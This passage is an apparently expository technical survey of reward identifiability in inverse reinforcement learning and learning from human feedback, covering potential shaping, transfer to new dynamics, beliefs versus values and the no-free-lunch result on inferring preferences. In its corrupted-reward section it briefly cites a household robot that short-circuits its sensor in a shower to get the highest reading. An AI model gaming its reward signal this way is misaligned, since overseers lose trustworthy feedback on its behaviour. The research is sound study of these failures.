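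For the two noisy agents, the guarantee covers every policy, not just the best one. Skalse (2025) proves in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that all rewards compatible with such an agent's policy rank the policies in that environment in the same order. Learning algorithms often stop short of the best policy, but the shared ranking ensures that any policy change that is an improvement under the inferred reward is also one under the true reward.

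An optimal agent's policy does not determine the full ranking of policies. A reward of 1 for switching in s0 and 1 for staying in s1 has the same optimal policy as the original reward. If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, always staying is worth 1 on average under the original reward and always switching is worth 0. Under the second reward, both are worth 1, so an engineer using it would see no reason to prefer a robot that always stays to one that always switches.

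The optimal agent must also take all of its best actions some of the time. Skalse proves that no other rule for choosing among equally good actions gives the observer enough information. In the two-state example, an agent that always breaks ties in favour of staying has only four possible policies, too few to distinguish nine classes of reward. An observer who sees it stay in both states cannot tell whether staying is better than switching or just as good. If the observer guesses that they are equally good, a robot acting on that guess may switch when it should stay.

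All these guarantees assume that the observer has the right model of the planner or labeller and that the environment stays the same.

### Using the reward in a different environment

Suppose an observer has inferred the shaped reward from the two-state example, with −0.5 for staying in s0, 0 for switching in s0, 0 for staying in s1 and −1.5 for switching in s1. This reward works perfectly in the original environment. Now suppose the two actions swap effects in s0, so that "stay" moves the agent to s1 and "switch" keeps it in s0. Nothing changes in s1.

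With the true reward, an agent in s0 chooses "stay", moves to s1 and remains there, which is worth 1. With the shaped reward, "stay" gives −0.5 and leads to a state where the agent can get at most 0, while "switch" gives 0. The agent therefore chooses "switch" forever, which is worth 0 by the true reward, the worst possible result. The −0.5 was a penalty for ending up in s0 again, but the observer stored it under the action "stay", which now leads to s1.

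The failure disappears if the observer makes the shaping term depend on the next state. The penalty of 0.5 then applies to any move from s0 back to s0, whichever action causes it. By the shaping theorem, the true and shaped rewards have the same optimal policies under any dynamics, including the new ones.

But a reward that depends on the next state is also subject to S′-redistribution. Data from the original environment do not constrain the reward for going from s0 to s1 by "stay", so the observer might have set it to −2. The table compares the two plans available to an agent in s0 after the swap.

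| Reward | Move to s1 and remain | Remain in s0 | Choice in s0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | "stay" |
| Shaped, stored on state and action | −0.5 | 0 | "switch" |
| Shaped, stored with the next state | 0 | −1 | "stay" |
| The same, with −2 for going from s0 to s1 by "stay" | −2 | −1 | "switch" |

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this last failure. Let P₁ be the dynamics where the observer learned the reward and P₂ the dynamics where the robot will use it. For any choice of numbers L(s,a), one for each state and action, some S′-redistribution of the true reward under P₁ has an average of exactly L(s,a) under P₂ wherever the two dynamics differ. Because it is an S′-redistribution under P₁, this reward fits the data as well as the true reward does.

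The proof handles each state and action separately. The rewards for the possible next states must satisfy two linear equations: their average under P₁ must equal the true average, and their average under P₂ must equal L(s,a). Two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other, so the equations always have a solution. For example, if an action succeeds half the time under P₁ and 60% of the time under P₂, rewards of 500 for success and −500 for failure average 0 under P₁ and 100 under P₂.

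The result applies to every source that leaves S′-redistribution open, including Q-values and anything computed from them. Skalse's thesis adds that the two dynamics need to differ for only one action in one state. He measures the difference between two rewards from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to a maximum of 1. However small the change in the dynamics, two rewards that fit the same data can differ by an amount arbitrarily close to 1 in the new environment.

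This is a worst case, and small changes in the dynamics produce it only when rewards are extreme. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, and an action's chance of success rises from 50% to 51%, its average reward changes by at most 0.02. An observer who has reason to assume a limit on the size of the rewards can therefore rule out the most extreme failures when the environment changes only slightly.

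Larger changes can cause a failure with ordinary rewards. Skalse gives the example of a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. One reward gives 1 for each of those three moves, −1 for left, up-left and down-left, and 0 for straight up or down. Another gives 5 for up-right, −1 for right and down-right, −5 for up-left, 1 for left and down-left, and 0 for straight up or down. On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both rewards, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0, so both rewards lead to the same behaviour. (Skalse uses 3 instead of 5, which makes the averages under the two rewards proportional rather than equal.) If the grid stops being slippery, an agent with the first reward goes right and an agent with the second goes left.

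A change of discount causes the same problem for any data source that cannot rule out potential shaping, provided that the agent's actions affect where it goes. With a discount of 0.5, a bonus of 50 for entering a state and a penalty of 100 for leaving it at the next step cancel out. With a discount of 0.6, they leave a net loss of 10, and larger bonuses and penalties would leave a larger loss.

Other agents are part of the environment too. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, consider a ranger who must infer what a poacher wants from how the poacher responds to patrols. Suppose the ranger guards each of two sites half the time. A poacher who gets 4 at an unguarded site and 0 at a guarded one expects 2 from either site. So does a poacher who gets 2 wherever he goes because he doesn't mind being caught. Both divide their time equally between the sites.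 If the ranger guarded only the first site, the poacher who minds being caught would favour the second, while the other would still be indifferent.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no method that uses only responses to a single fixed strategy can reliably bring the leader's loss below a certain level, however many responses it uses. Their algorithm instead chooses informative strategies, and the leader's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations.

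### Predictions that survive

Economists usually infer rewards to predict behaviour under conditions nobody has observed. Denmark, for instance, has long had one of the highest taxes on new cars in the world. Rawat and Rust note that the rate has varied so little that past data alone could not show what effect a lower rate would have. Economists call such a prediction a counterfactual, and it is identified if every reward that fits the data leads to the same prediction.

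Earlier research had shown that adding a fixed amount to a reward gives an identified prediction of behaviour, but that changing the dynamics generally does not. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) derives the conditions under which almost any other change gives an identified prediction. Removing an action does, although there are further conditions if some states disappear along with it. Giving one group of agents another group's rewards does so only in special cases. Changing a reward by a percentage does so only under restrictive conditions, which economists have to check against the data.

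The soft-optimal agent in the two-state example shows why changing a reward by a fixed amount is safer than changing it by a percentage. The agent leaves s1 about 21% of the time under both the true reward and the shaped one. A bonus of 0.75 for switching in s1 would raise this to 33% under either reward, because adding the same amount to both leaves the shaping term between them unchanged. Halving the reward for switching in s1, however, would leave the true reward at 0 and the prediction at 21%, but would raise the shaped reward from −1.5 to −0.75 and the prediction to 33%. Removing an action is also safe, because it leaves the shaping terms of the other actions unchanged.

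Economists usually get a single answer by setting the reward of one action to zero in every state. This is harmless in models of one-off choices, but *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) warns that it is not in dynamic models. If an economist sets the reward for staying to zero in the two-state example, the data imply a reward of 1 for switching into s1 and −2 for switching out. An agent that earns a steady income in s1 then looks like one that receives a lump sum on entry and pays a penalty on exit. After the swap in s0, an agent maximising this reward would also choose "switch" forever, since it would collect the entry payment at every step without entering s1.

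Kalouptsidi and colleagues found similar errors in a simulated model of firms entering and leaving a market. Researchers cannot use data on entry and exit to separate a firm's fixed costs, its entry cost and the scrap value it recovers when it leaves, so they usually set one of the three to zero. If they set fixed costs to zero, the market looks very profitable, and the estimated entry costs and scrap values have to be high to explain why firms don't enter and stay more often. The model then fits the data perfectly but overestimates how many firms would enter and leave if the government paid a percentage of their entry costs. If they set the scrap value to zero instead, the predicted effect of this subsidy can be in the wrong direction.

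Kalouptsidi and colleagues also examined the problem using data on American farmland. An earlier model by Scott assumed that some of the costs of switching land between crops and other uses were zero. They used land resale prices as a measure of the value function, which let them estimate those costs and reject the assumption. Both versions of the model made the same prediction about how land use would respond in the long run to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting crops, which resembles a tax on fertiliser. The resale prices added information that the farmers' choices did not contain, though using them required further assumptions about land markets.

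Assuming a particular form for the reward can make some predictions identifiable. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that most published predictions about more volatile markets, which involve a change in the dynamics, are identified if we accept the researchers' formula for the reward, so these predictions are only as reliable as that formula. Predictions about welfare are harder to identify than predictions about behaviour, because knowing how people would act is necessary but not sufficient for knowing how much better or worse off they would be.

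When no such assumption is credible, an economist can report the range of answers that the data allow. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues show in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* that when the answer is a single number, such as a policy's average effect on welfare, this range is an interval whose endpoints the economist can compute.

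## Same values, different rewards and beliefs

Most of the results so far assume that the observer knows what the agent believes its actions will lead to. Without that knowledge, even a complete list of how much the agent values each state does not determine what it wants. A trainee could value her post the same amount whether she enjoys the work or finds it dull but expects a promotion.

To put this in symbols, fix the agent's policy. Let r(s) be its average reward in state s, and let P hold the probabilities, as the agent believes them, of which state comes next. The value function then satisfies

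V = r + γPV

where PV is the average value of the next state. Now choose any other dynamics P′ and define

r′ = V − γP′V

Rearranging gives V = r′ + γP′V, which has only one solution for V when the discount γ is below 1. V is therefore the value function of an agent with reward r′ and beliefs P′. Whatever beliefs the observer attributes to the agent, some reward yields the same values V.

In the two-state example, V(s0) = 1 and V(s1) = 2. The original agent expects to move from s0 to s1 and stay there, so its rewards are 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 in s0 and 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 in s1. A second agent expects to stay wherever it is. Its reward in s1 is also 1, but in s0 it gets 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 per step. The original agent values s0 only because it leads to s1, like the trainee waiting for promotion, while the second is rewarded for being in s0, like the one who likes her job. If both learn that they can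 no longer move from s0 to s1, the value of s0 falls to 0 for the original agent but stays at 1 for the second.

The values partly limit what the reward can be. Whatever the agent believes, the average value it expects the next state to have must lie between the lowest and highest values of any state, which here are 1 and 2. The reward in s0 must therefore lie between 0 and 0.5, and the reward in s1 between 1 and 1.5, so s1 is the more rewarding state under any beliefs. In general, the reward in the state with the highest value must exceed the reward in the state with the lowest value by at least (1 − γ) times the difference between the two values. This minimum is half the difference with a discount of 0.5, but only a hundredth of it with a discount of 0.99. We can therefore infer less from an agent's values about what it wants for its own sake when it cares more about the distant future.

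### What Q-values add

Q-values show how much the agent values each action, which is more than V shows. If the observer also knows the dynamics, they determine the average reward of every action:

r(s,a) = Q⋆(s,a) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V⋆(s′)

If the observer doesn't know what the agent believes, replacing P in this formula with any other dynamics P′ also gives a reward that fits. Suppose an agent in the two-state example believes that it will stay in its current state whichever action it takes.

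| State | Action | Q⋆ | Reward if the agent believes the actions work | Reward if it believes they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | stay | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| s0 | switch | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| s1 | stay | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| s1 | switch | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The agent in the last column chooses "switch" in s0 because it likes switching there, and avoids it in s1 because it dislikes switching there. Its Q-values are the same as the original agent's, so an optimal or Boltzmann-rational agent would behave identically with either reward. A sensible agent would give up this mistaken belief the first time it moved, but mistaken beliefs about rare or distant consequences can last much longer.

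Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which the economist can estimate from data. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. They also point out that when the reward is obvious, economists can instead infer beliefs from behaviour. For example, they can use professional tennis players' serves to infer what the players believe about their chances of winning a game.

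The same ambiguity is useful to engineers, because many artificial agents plan with a learned model of their environment, and the plans can be good even if the model is wrong about irrelevant details. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent if they yield the same Bellman updates for a given set of policies and functions. A Bellman update takes a guess v at the value of each state and returns r + γPv. In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a model explicitly consists of a reward and dynamics, so an error in one can offset an error in the other.

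The two trainees have value-equivalent models for the function V = (1, 2), because both updates return (1, 2). For a function that is zero everywhere, the updates differ because they return the rewards, (0, 1) and (0.5, 1). With n states and a fixed policy, n suitably different functions are enough to determine both the reward and the dynamics, but an observer who knows only V has only one such function. Grimm argues that value equivalence explains the success of several planning systems, including the game-playing program MuZero, because it lets them use their limited capacity on what matters for the task. An observer therefore can't assume that an agent that plans well for one task has accurate beliefs about its environment.

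### Probabilities and utilities

Decision theorists have long known a simpler version of the problem. In their theory a state is an uncertain fact, such as whether a river will flood. An agent that gives state s a probability p(s), and gets utility u(s,x) from receiving x in that state, prefers the option with the highest total of p(s)u(s,x) over all states. But for any other probabilities q(s) above zero,

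p(s)u(s,x) = q(s) · [p(s)u(s,x)/q(s)]

An agent with beliefs q and the utility in square brackets makes all the same choices.

Suppose a householder will pay up to £25 for insurance that pays her £100 if the river floods. The sums are small enough that each extra pound is worth as much to her as the last. She may think the chance of a flood is 25% and value money equally whether or not it floods. Or she may think the chance is 10% but value money three times as much in a flood, when she would have repairs to pay for. At a price of £25, her weighted expected gain is 0.1 × 3 × 75 = 22.5 and her expected loss is 0.9 × 25 = 22.5, so £25 is again the most she would pay. She could even think the chance is 50%, if she valued money only a third as much in a flood.

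Leonard Savage's 1954 theory derives a single set of probabilities from a person's choices. It requires her to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and it represents her choices with a utility that doesn't depend on the state. Only the first explanation of the householder's choice has such a utility, so an economist who applied the theory would conclude that she believes the chance of a flood is 25%. But the householder prefers more money to less whether or not it floods, so she meets the ranking requirement even if money is worth three times as much to her in a flood. The probability is unique because the theory assumes that her utility doesn't vary with the state.

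Edi Karni and others objected that the person may not actually believe this probability. In 1983 Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed also using the choices a person would make if she were told the probabilities. If the householder would still pay £25 after learning that the chance of a flood is 10%, money must be worth three times as much to her in a flood. If she would now pay only £10, she values money equally with or without a flood and had overestimated the risk. But these choices are hypothetical, so an observer can't find them in a record of what she has bought.

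Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out a further limit of theorems like Savage's in *General agents contain world models*. The theorems show that an agent behaves as if it had certain beliefs, but not that it has learned anything about its environment. An observer may be able to fit a utility and a set of beliefs even to an agent that acts entirely at random.

### When people judge by what they expect

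The same confusion between wants and expectations can arise when engineers train AI systems on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of behaviour fragments, an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices, and engineers train an agent to maximise that reward. The algorithm usually assumes that people score a fragment by its partial return, the total reward within it. Under that assumption, noisy comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition. But someone comparing two fragments of a chess game will probably prefer the one that ends in a stronger position, even though nobody has won in either.

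Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, study people who judge fragments by regret instead. Regret measures how far a fragment's actions fall short of the best available, and equals minus the sum of their optimal advantages. In one example, each step has a reward of −1 and two fragments each last two steps, so both have a partial return of −2. One follows the best route to the goal and has a regret of 0, while the other has a regret of 4. The partial-return model predicts indifference between the two, but most people would presumably prefer the first.

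If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by partial return, it learns the optimal advantage function and uses it as the reward. This is the true reward shaped with V⋆ as the potential, so it has the same optimal policy as the true reward as long as the dynamics stay the same. Knox and colleagues add that this holds whatever discount the engineers use to train the agent, because the best action in every state has a reward of 0 and no action has a higher one.

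In practice an algorithm learns only approximate advantages, and some errors are hard to detect. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change comparisons between fragments of equal length, so these comparisons can't show that the best score in each state should be 0. This matters if the agent can end the task. If every score is 0.1 too high, an agent can earn 0.1 per step by taking zero-advantage actions in a loop, so it may never finish. If every score is 0.1 too low, it has a reason to finish as soon as it can, even if it should carry on.

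Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small grid worlds with simulated judges. They compared an agent that maximised the learned scores as a long-run reward with one that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two agents performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which agent would do better by checking whether it was possible to earn a positive total by going round a loop, and whether the best policy ended the task. Adding fragments that continued past the end of the task, where there was nothing more to earn, brought the highest scores closer to 0 but did not fully correct them.

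The same analysis suggests why chatbot training may work better than its assumptions imply. Engineers often train a chatbot to choose each reply as if nothing after it mattered, which amounts to a discount of 0, although a conversation has many turns. If raters judge replies by their advantage, the highest-scoring reply is also the best one for the rest of the conversation, so the discount makes no difference. The method could therefore succeed even with a false model of its raters, but whether raters judge this way is an empirical question.

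### Mistaking value for reward

Advantages are safe to use as a reward in the original environment because they subtract the value of the current state. If an algorithm learns the value function instead, using it as the reward does not subtract this value, so an agent may collect reward repeatedly just for being in a high-value state.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how this can happen. Suppose a person compares two steps that start in the same state, and the algorithm is fitting a reward that depends only on the state. The starting state's reward is the same for both steps, so her choice depends only on how much she values the states where they end. If the algorithm treats her choices as judgments about rewards, it will record those values as rewards. With unlimited data and enough different comparisons, it learns exactly V plus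 a constant.

This would do no harm in the two-state example, because an agent that earned 1 per step in s0 and 2 in s1 would still go to s1 and stay there. Marklund and colleagues construct a three-state world where it does as much harm as possible. The agent begins in a waiting state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has only a small chance of reaching a stepping stone, which has a reward of −1. From there it can stay or go straight to a goal with a large reward, and from the goal it always returns to the waiting state.

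Let the chance of leaving the waiting state be 1% and the reward at the goal 100. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the most the agent can get. Because getting to the stepping stone takes so long, being there is almost as good as being at the goal:

| State | True reward | Value relative to the waiting state |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting state | 0 | 0 |
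| Stepping stone | −1 | 97.1 |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 |

An agent that treats these values as rewards gets 97.1 per step for staying on the stepping stone, but only about 1.9 per step for completing the cycle. It therefore never goes to the goal, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. A much smaller mistake has the same effect. If the learned reward is correct except that it gives 5 instead of −1 for the stepping stone, staying there earns 5 per step and completing the cycle earns about 1.

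Marklund and colleagues prove that if the learned reward mixes even a little value into the true reward, the agent gets stuck when the goal is rewarding enough and the chance of leaving the waiting state is small enough. Their theorem covers only this three-state world. They expect similar failures wherever the agent can't often return to the most rewarding states but can easily remain in states that are valuable only for what they lead to. They give an example from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

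### Separating goals from expectations

An algorithm can avoid this mistake by estimating both the reward and what the person expects to happen next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, assume that people score a fragment by its bootstrapped return:

r(s₀,a₀) + r(s₁,a₁) + … + V(s_T)

Here s_T is the state where the fragment ends, and V is how much future reward the person expects from it, which may be badly wrong. In their example, a robot on a grid is looking for treasure. Someone who believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right may want it to move left, away from the treasure. An algorithm that interprets her choices as advantages and assumes she knows how the grid works would infer that she wants the robot to be on the left.

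The reward can be separated from V because V cancels in some comparisons. Suppose the person chooses between starting in state s′ and reaching s′ by taking action a in state s. The first option is worth V(s′) to her and the second is worth r(s,a) + V(s′), so her choice depends only on r(s,a), however mistaken her expectations are.

Marklund and Van Roy assume that some reward function represents what the person wants over the long run, and that she judges a fragment by imagining how it will continue, using some fixed policy and dynamics that need not be correct. They also assume she believes that where the fragment ends makes no difference to how often each state occurs in the long run. They prove that any reward that, together with some value function, explains all her comparisons also represents her long-run preferences. This reward may differ from her own by a constant, which makes no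 difference in a task that never ends.

To rule out potential shaping, the comparisons must include fragments that start in different states. If both fragments always start in the same state, the observer could add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition and subtract Φ from V without changing any comparison. The added terms telescope, as in shaping, so each fragment's score would change by −Φ(s₀), which is the same for both fragments. Raters of chatbots usually compare two replies to the same prompt, so a bootstrapped model fitted to their choices alone would not rule out potential shaping.

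Marklund and Van Roy tested the method with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top-right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. One understood how the grid worked, and the other believed that the robot could pass through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. They therefore made different choices, but the algorithm recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step fragments to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the simulated people gave more weight to the future, and faster when both fragments ended in the same state, because the people's expectations about what would happen next then cancelled out.

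The simulation used the same model to generate and interpret the choices. Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when the generating and interpreting models differ. The table shows whether the learned reward would lead an agent to do what the person wants in the same environment, given unlimited data and an algorithm that knows the true dynamics.

| How the person judges | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes advantage | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
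|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advantage, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advantage, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped model works whenever one of the others does. It includes partial return as the special case where V is zero everywhere. But no model in the table can recover the goals of someone who judges by advantage and has mistaken beliefs.

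Even when the method works, we can't fully recover what the person believes. If we know her reward and her value function, we can calculate the average value of the states she expects next. But with more than two states, many sets of probabilities give the same average.

### Recovering beliefs when the goals are known

Richens and colleagues consider an observer who knows an agent's policy and goal and infers the dynamics, whereas in IRL the observer knows the policy and the dynamics and infers the goal. Their agent takes a goal as an input, as a robot does when it follows instructions, and the observer can see what the agent would do for any goal.

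The goals are to reach certain states, either at the next step or eventually, and sometimes to take a particular action there. The observer can combine these goals into sequences, or give the agent a choice of two sequences. On every goal with up to n sequential steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions. Its dynamics must not change over time, and the agent must see the full state and act without randomness.

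The method uses either-or goals. Suppose an action works 60% of the time and the observer wants to learn this probability. The observer can give the agent the goal of trying the action 100 times and having it work either at most k times or more than k times. The agent must commit to one of these options with its first move. A competent agent chooses "more than k" if k is 40 and "at most k" if k is 80. Its choice changes when k is near 60, which reveals the probability.

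Richens and colleagues prove that if the true probability of a transition is p, an observer can recover it from the policy with an error of at most

√( 2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent that handles sequences of 101 goals perfectly, the error is at most 0.07. If the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the limit rises to 0.22, but with the same relative success rate on sequences of 10,001 goals, it falls to 0.02. So an agent can fail most of the time and still have to contain an accurate model, if its goals are long enough. Rare events are an exception. If the transition has probability 0.01, the error can be as large as 0.014 even for the perfect agent with 101 goals, so the agent's model might give the event a probability of zero.

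A value-equivalent model is enough for a single task, but not for an agent that must do well at many. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent which is optimal only for goals about the next state need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. They tested a simplified version of their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater length n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of their environment.

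None of this contradicts the earlier results, because the method requires knowing the agent's goals. An observer who doesn't know them can't tell whether an agent chose "at most k" because it believes the action rarely works or because it doesn't want the action to work. The same problem arose with the driver who passed the petrol station. Richens and colleagues avoid it by assuming the agent is competent, since an agent that succeeds at nearly every goal it is given must be acting on those goals.

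Competence also ensures that the recovered dynamics are the true ones. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent does well only by the standards of its own model of the world, the same method recovers that model, including its mistakes. An observer could therefore learn the beliefs of an instruction-following agent by giving it goals, then use those beliefs to interpret what it does without instructions. This would work only if the agent's beliefs were the same in both situations. The observer would still need to know the agent's planner, and even then could identify the reward only up to potential shaping.

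## When the planner is unknown: the no-free-lunch theorem and the failure of simplicity

An observer who knows nothing about an agent's planner cannot rule out any reward function, even after learning everything the agent would ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They also concluded that preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the same data, would not help.

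Armstrong first presented the idea informally, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, with an agent that can press two buttons. It starts by pressing the first, and switches to the other whenever somebody outside presses a third button, X. Perhaps the agent wants to obey whoever controls X, and does so perfectly. Perhaps it wants to press the first button, and X causes a fault. Or perhaps it wants to press the second, and starts with a fault that X repairs. Someone who has read its whole program can predict every press and still not know which explanation is right.

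### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the agent's complete policy, so watching the agent for longer would provide no new information. Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, they let p be the planner that returns π for every reward.

With a known soft-optimal planner, the policy leaves one number per state undetermined. With an unknown planner it leaves the whole reward undetermined.

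Watching the agent in more environments would normally help. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who sees an optimal agent's policy under all possible dynamics can recover its reward except for the zero point and the scale. But that works because the observer knows the agent is optimal everywhere, and an unknown planner might respond differently in each environment. If the driver from the petrol station turns round when she hears that the next station has closed, she may have wanted petrol all along, or she may have wanted to keep driving and panicked at the news.

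Asking people to compare outcomes doesn't avoid the problem either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result, along with that of Cao and colleagues, as a difficulty for learning from demonstrations, which it contrasts with interactive feedback. But a comparison is also behaviour produced by a planner. If a labeller's errors follow the softmax model, her choice probabilities depend only on β times the return G of each fragment. Reversing the signs of both β and the reward leaves every probability unchanged, because (−β)(−G) = βG. The same choices could therefore come from someone with the opposite reward who tends to pick the fragment she likes less. Nobody would believe this about a real labeller, but the reason for rejecting it has to come from something other than her choices.

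### How much a robot could lose

Suppose engineers build a robot to act on a person's behalf without knowing her planner. The robot's regret is how far its score on her true reward falls short of the highest score it could have achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann take a lower limit on this regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), a study of robots that learn from faulty reward signals.

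In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the highest possible reading. If that reading is false, the robot does badly by trusting it. But if any reading may be false, the robot has as much reason to doubt the reward for baking cakes. To make this precise, they pair each true reward R, with values between 0 and 1, with the reward 1 − R. If R and a fault C produce certain readings, then 1 − R produces the same readings under a fault that first turns each value x into 1 − x and then applies C.

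In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the person's policy takes the place of the faulty readings. Rewards range from −1 to 1, so if R is a candidate, −R is too. Let R be the candidate with the largest gap between its best achievable value M and its worst achievable value m, and let V be the value of the robot's policy under R.

If R is the true reward, the robot's regret is M − V. If −R is the true reward, the best achievable value is −m and the robot gets −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, which is the largest regret any policy could have under any reward. So whatever the robot does, its regret is at least half of this maximum under at least one of R and −R.

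In the two-state example, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a start in s1, an agent can earn between −2 and 2, so the worst possible regret is 4. The theorem guarantees only that some reward makes the robot's regret at least 2, but the regret can be much higher. If the robot always takes the same action whenever it is in a given state, a reward of −1 for the actions it takes and 1 for the others gives it a regret of 4. A robot that chooses each action half the time has a regret of at most 2.5, but it does so by ignoring everything it knows about the person.

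Results of this kind have the name "no-free-lunch theorems", after a 1997 paper by Wolpert and Macready on optimisation. They concern what could happen when every hypothesis is open, and an observer who considers some planners more probable than others can do better. The probability of a policy given a reward is

P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R,p) P(p), with the sum running over planners p

and observing the agent does not supply P(p), the observer's initial probability for each planner. Simplicity is the natural candidate for supplying it.

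### Degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann first construct three explanations that fit any policy but are useless for finding out what the agent wants. Each is a degenerate planner-reward pair in which one member encodes the whole policy.

For a policy π, the indifferent planner follows π whatever the reward is, so it can be paired with a reward of zero. A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so it follows π if the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, so it follows π if the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

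The last pair is an example of a general construction. Every planner p has a negated planner −p, which responds to each reward R as p would respond to −R, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so every explanation (p, R) has a negated counterpart (−p, −R) that predicts the same behaviour.

The optimal agent in the two-state example switches in s0 and stays in s1. All five explanations in the table predict this exactly.

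| Explanation | What the planner does | Stay in s0 | Switch in s0 | Stay in s1 | Switch in s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Maximises long-run value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Indifferent | Switches in s0 and stays in s1, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | Maximises immediate reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | Minimises immediate reward | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Intended, negated | Minimises long-run value | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

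A robot that maximised the greedy pair's reward would copy the agent. With a reward of zero, it could do anything. With either of the negative rewards, it would never stay in s1, so it would earn nothing by the true reward.

Copying is harmless here because the agent makes no mistakes. Now suppose the agent still wants to be in s1 but has a habit of staying wherever it is. The greedy pair then gives a reward of 1 for staying in s0 as well, and a robot that maximised this reward would leave the agent stuck there. Under the intended explanation, the habit reduces the agent's reward by 1 if it starts in s0 and by nothing if it starts in s1. The indifferent and greedy pairs imply that the agent never makes a mistake, and the anti-greedy pair implies that it makes the same mistake at every step. None of these three pairs would help someone who wanted to correct the agent's mistakes and keep its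 goals.

### Why simplicity does not exclude them

All these explanations look contrived, so Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits, might seem to rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the list of tosses itself. In terms of probability, Occam's razor halves an explanation's prior probability for each extra bit of complexity.

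The degenerate pairs survive a preference for simplicity because each can be built by adding to the shortest program for any pair (p,R) that fits the policy π. The first addition is an instruction to run p on R, which outputs π. The indifferent pair then needs a planner that ignores its input and returns π, and a reward of zero. The greedy pair needs a reward that runs π and returns 1 if the action matches and 0 if it doesn't, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The anti-greedy pair negates both the planner and the reward of the greedy pair.

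The added code is the same whatever π is. If it takes at most c bits, then

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p,R) + c

This holds for every pair that fits the policy, including the simplest, so each of the three degenerate pairs is at most c bits more complex than the simplest. In an ordinary programming language c would be small, since finding the action with the highest reward needs only a loop and a comparison, whereas a program that reproduced everything a person might do would be enormous.

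The same method works for negation. Adding two minus signs turns a program for (p,R) into one for (−p,−R), and negating again gives back the original pair. The shortest programs for the two pairs therefore differ in length by at most c bits, so simplicity barely helps to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Even a small difference in length can make a large difference in probability. An explanation that is 10 bits shorter is about a thousand times more probable, and one that is 20 bits shorter is about a million times more probable. An observer who chose the shortest program might therefore reject the negated pair with confidence. But the theorem doesn't show which pair is shorter, and that may depend on a detail of the programming language, such as whether its built-in search returns the largest number or the smallest.

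### What remains a conjecture

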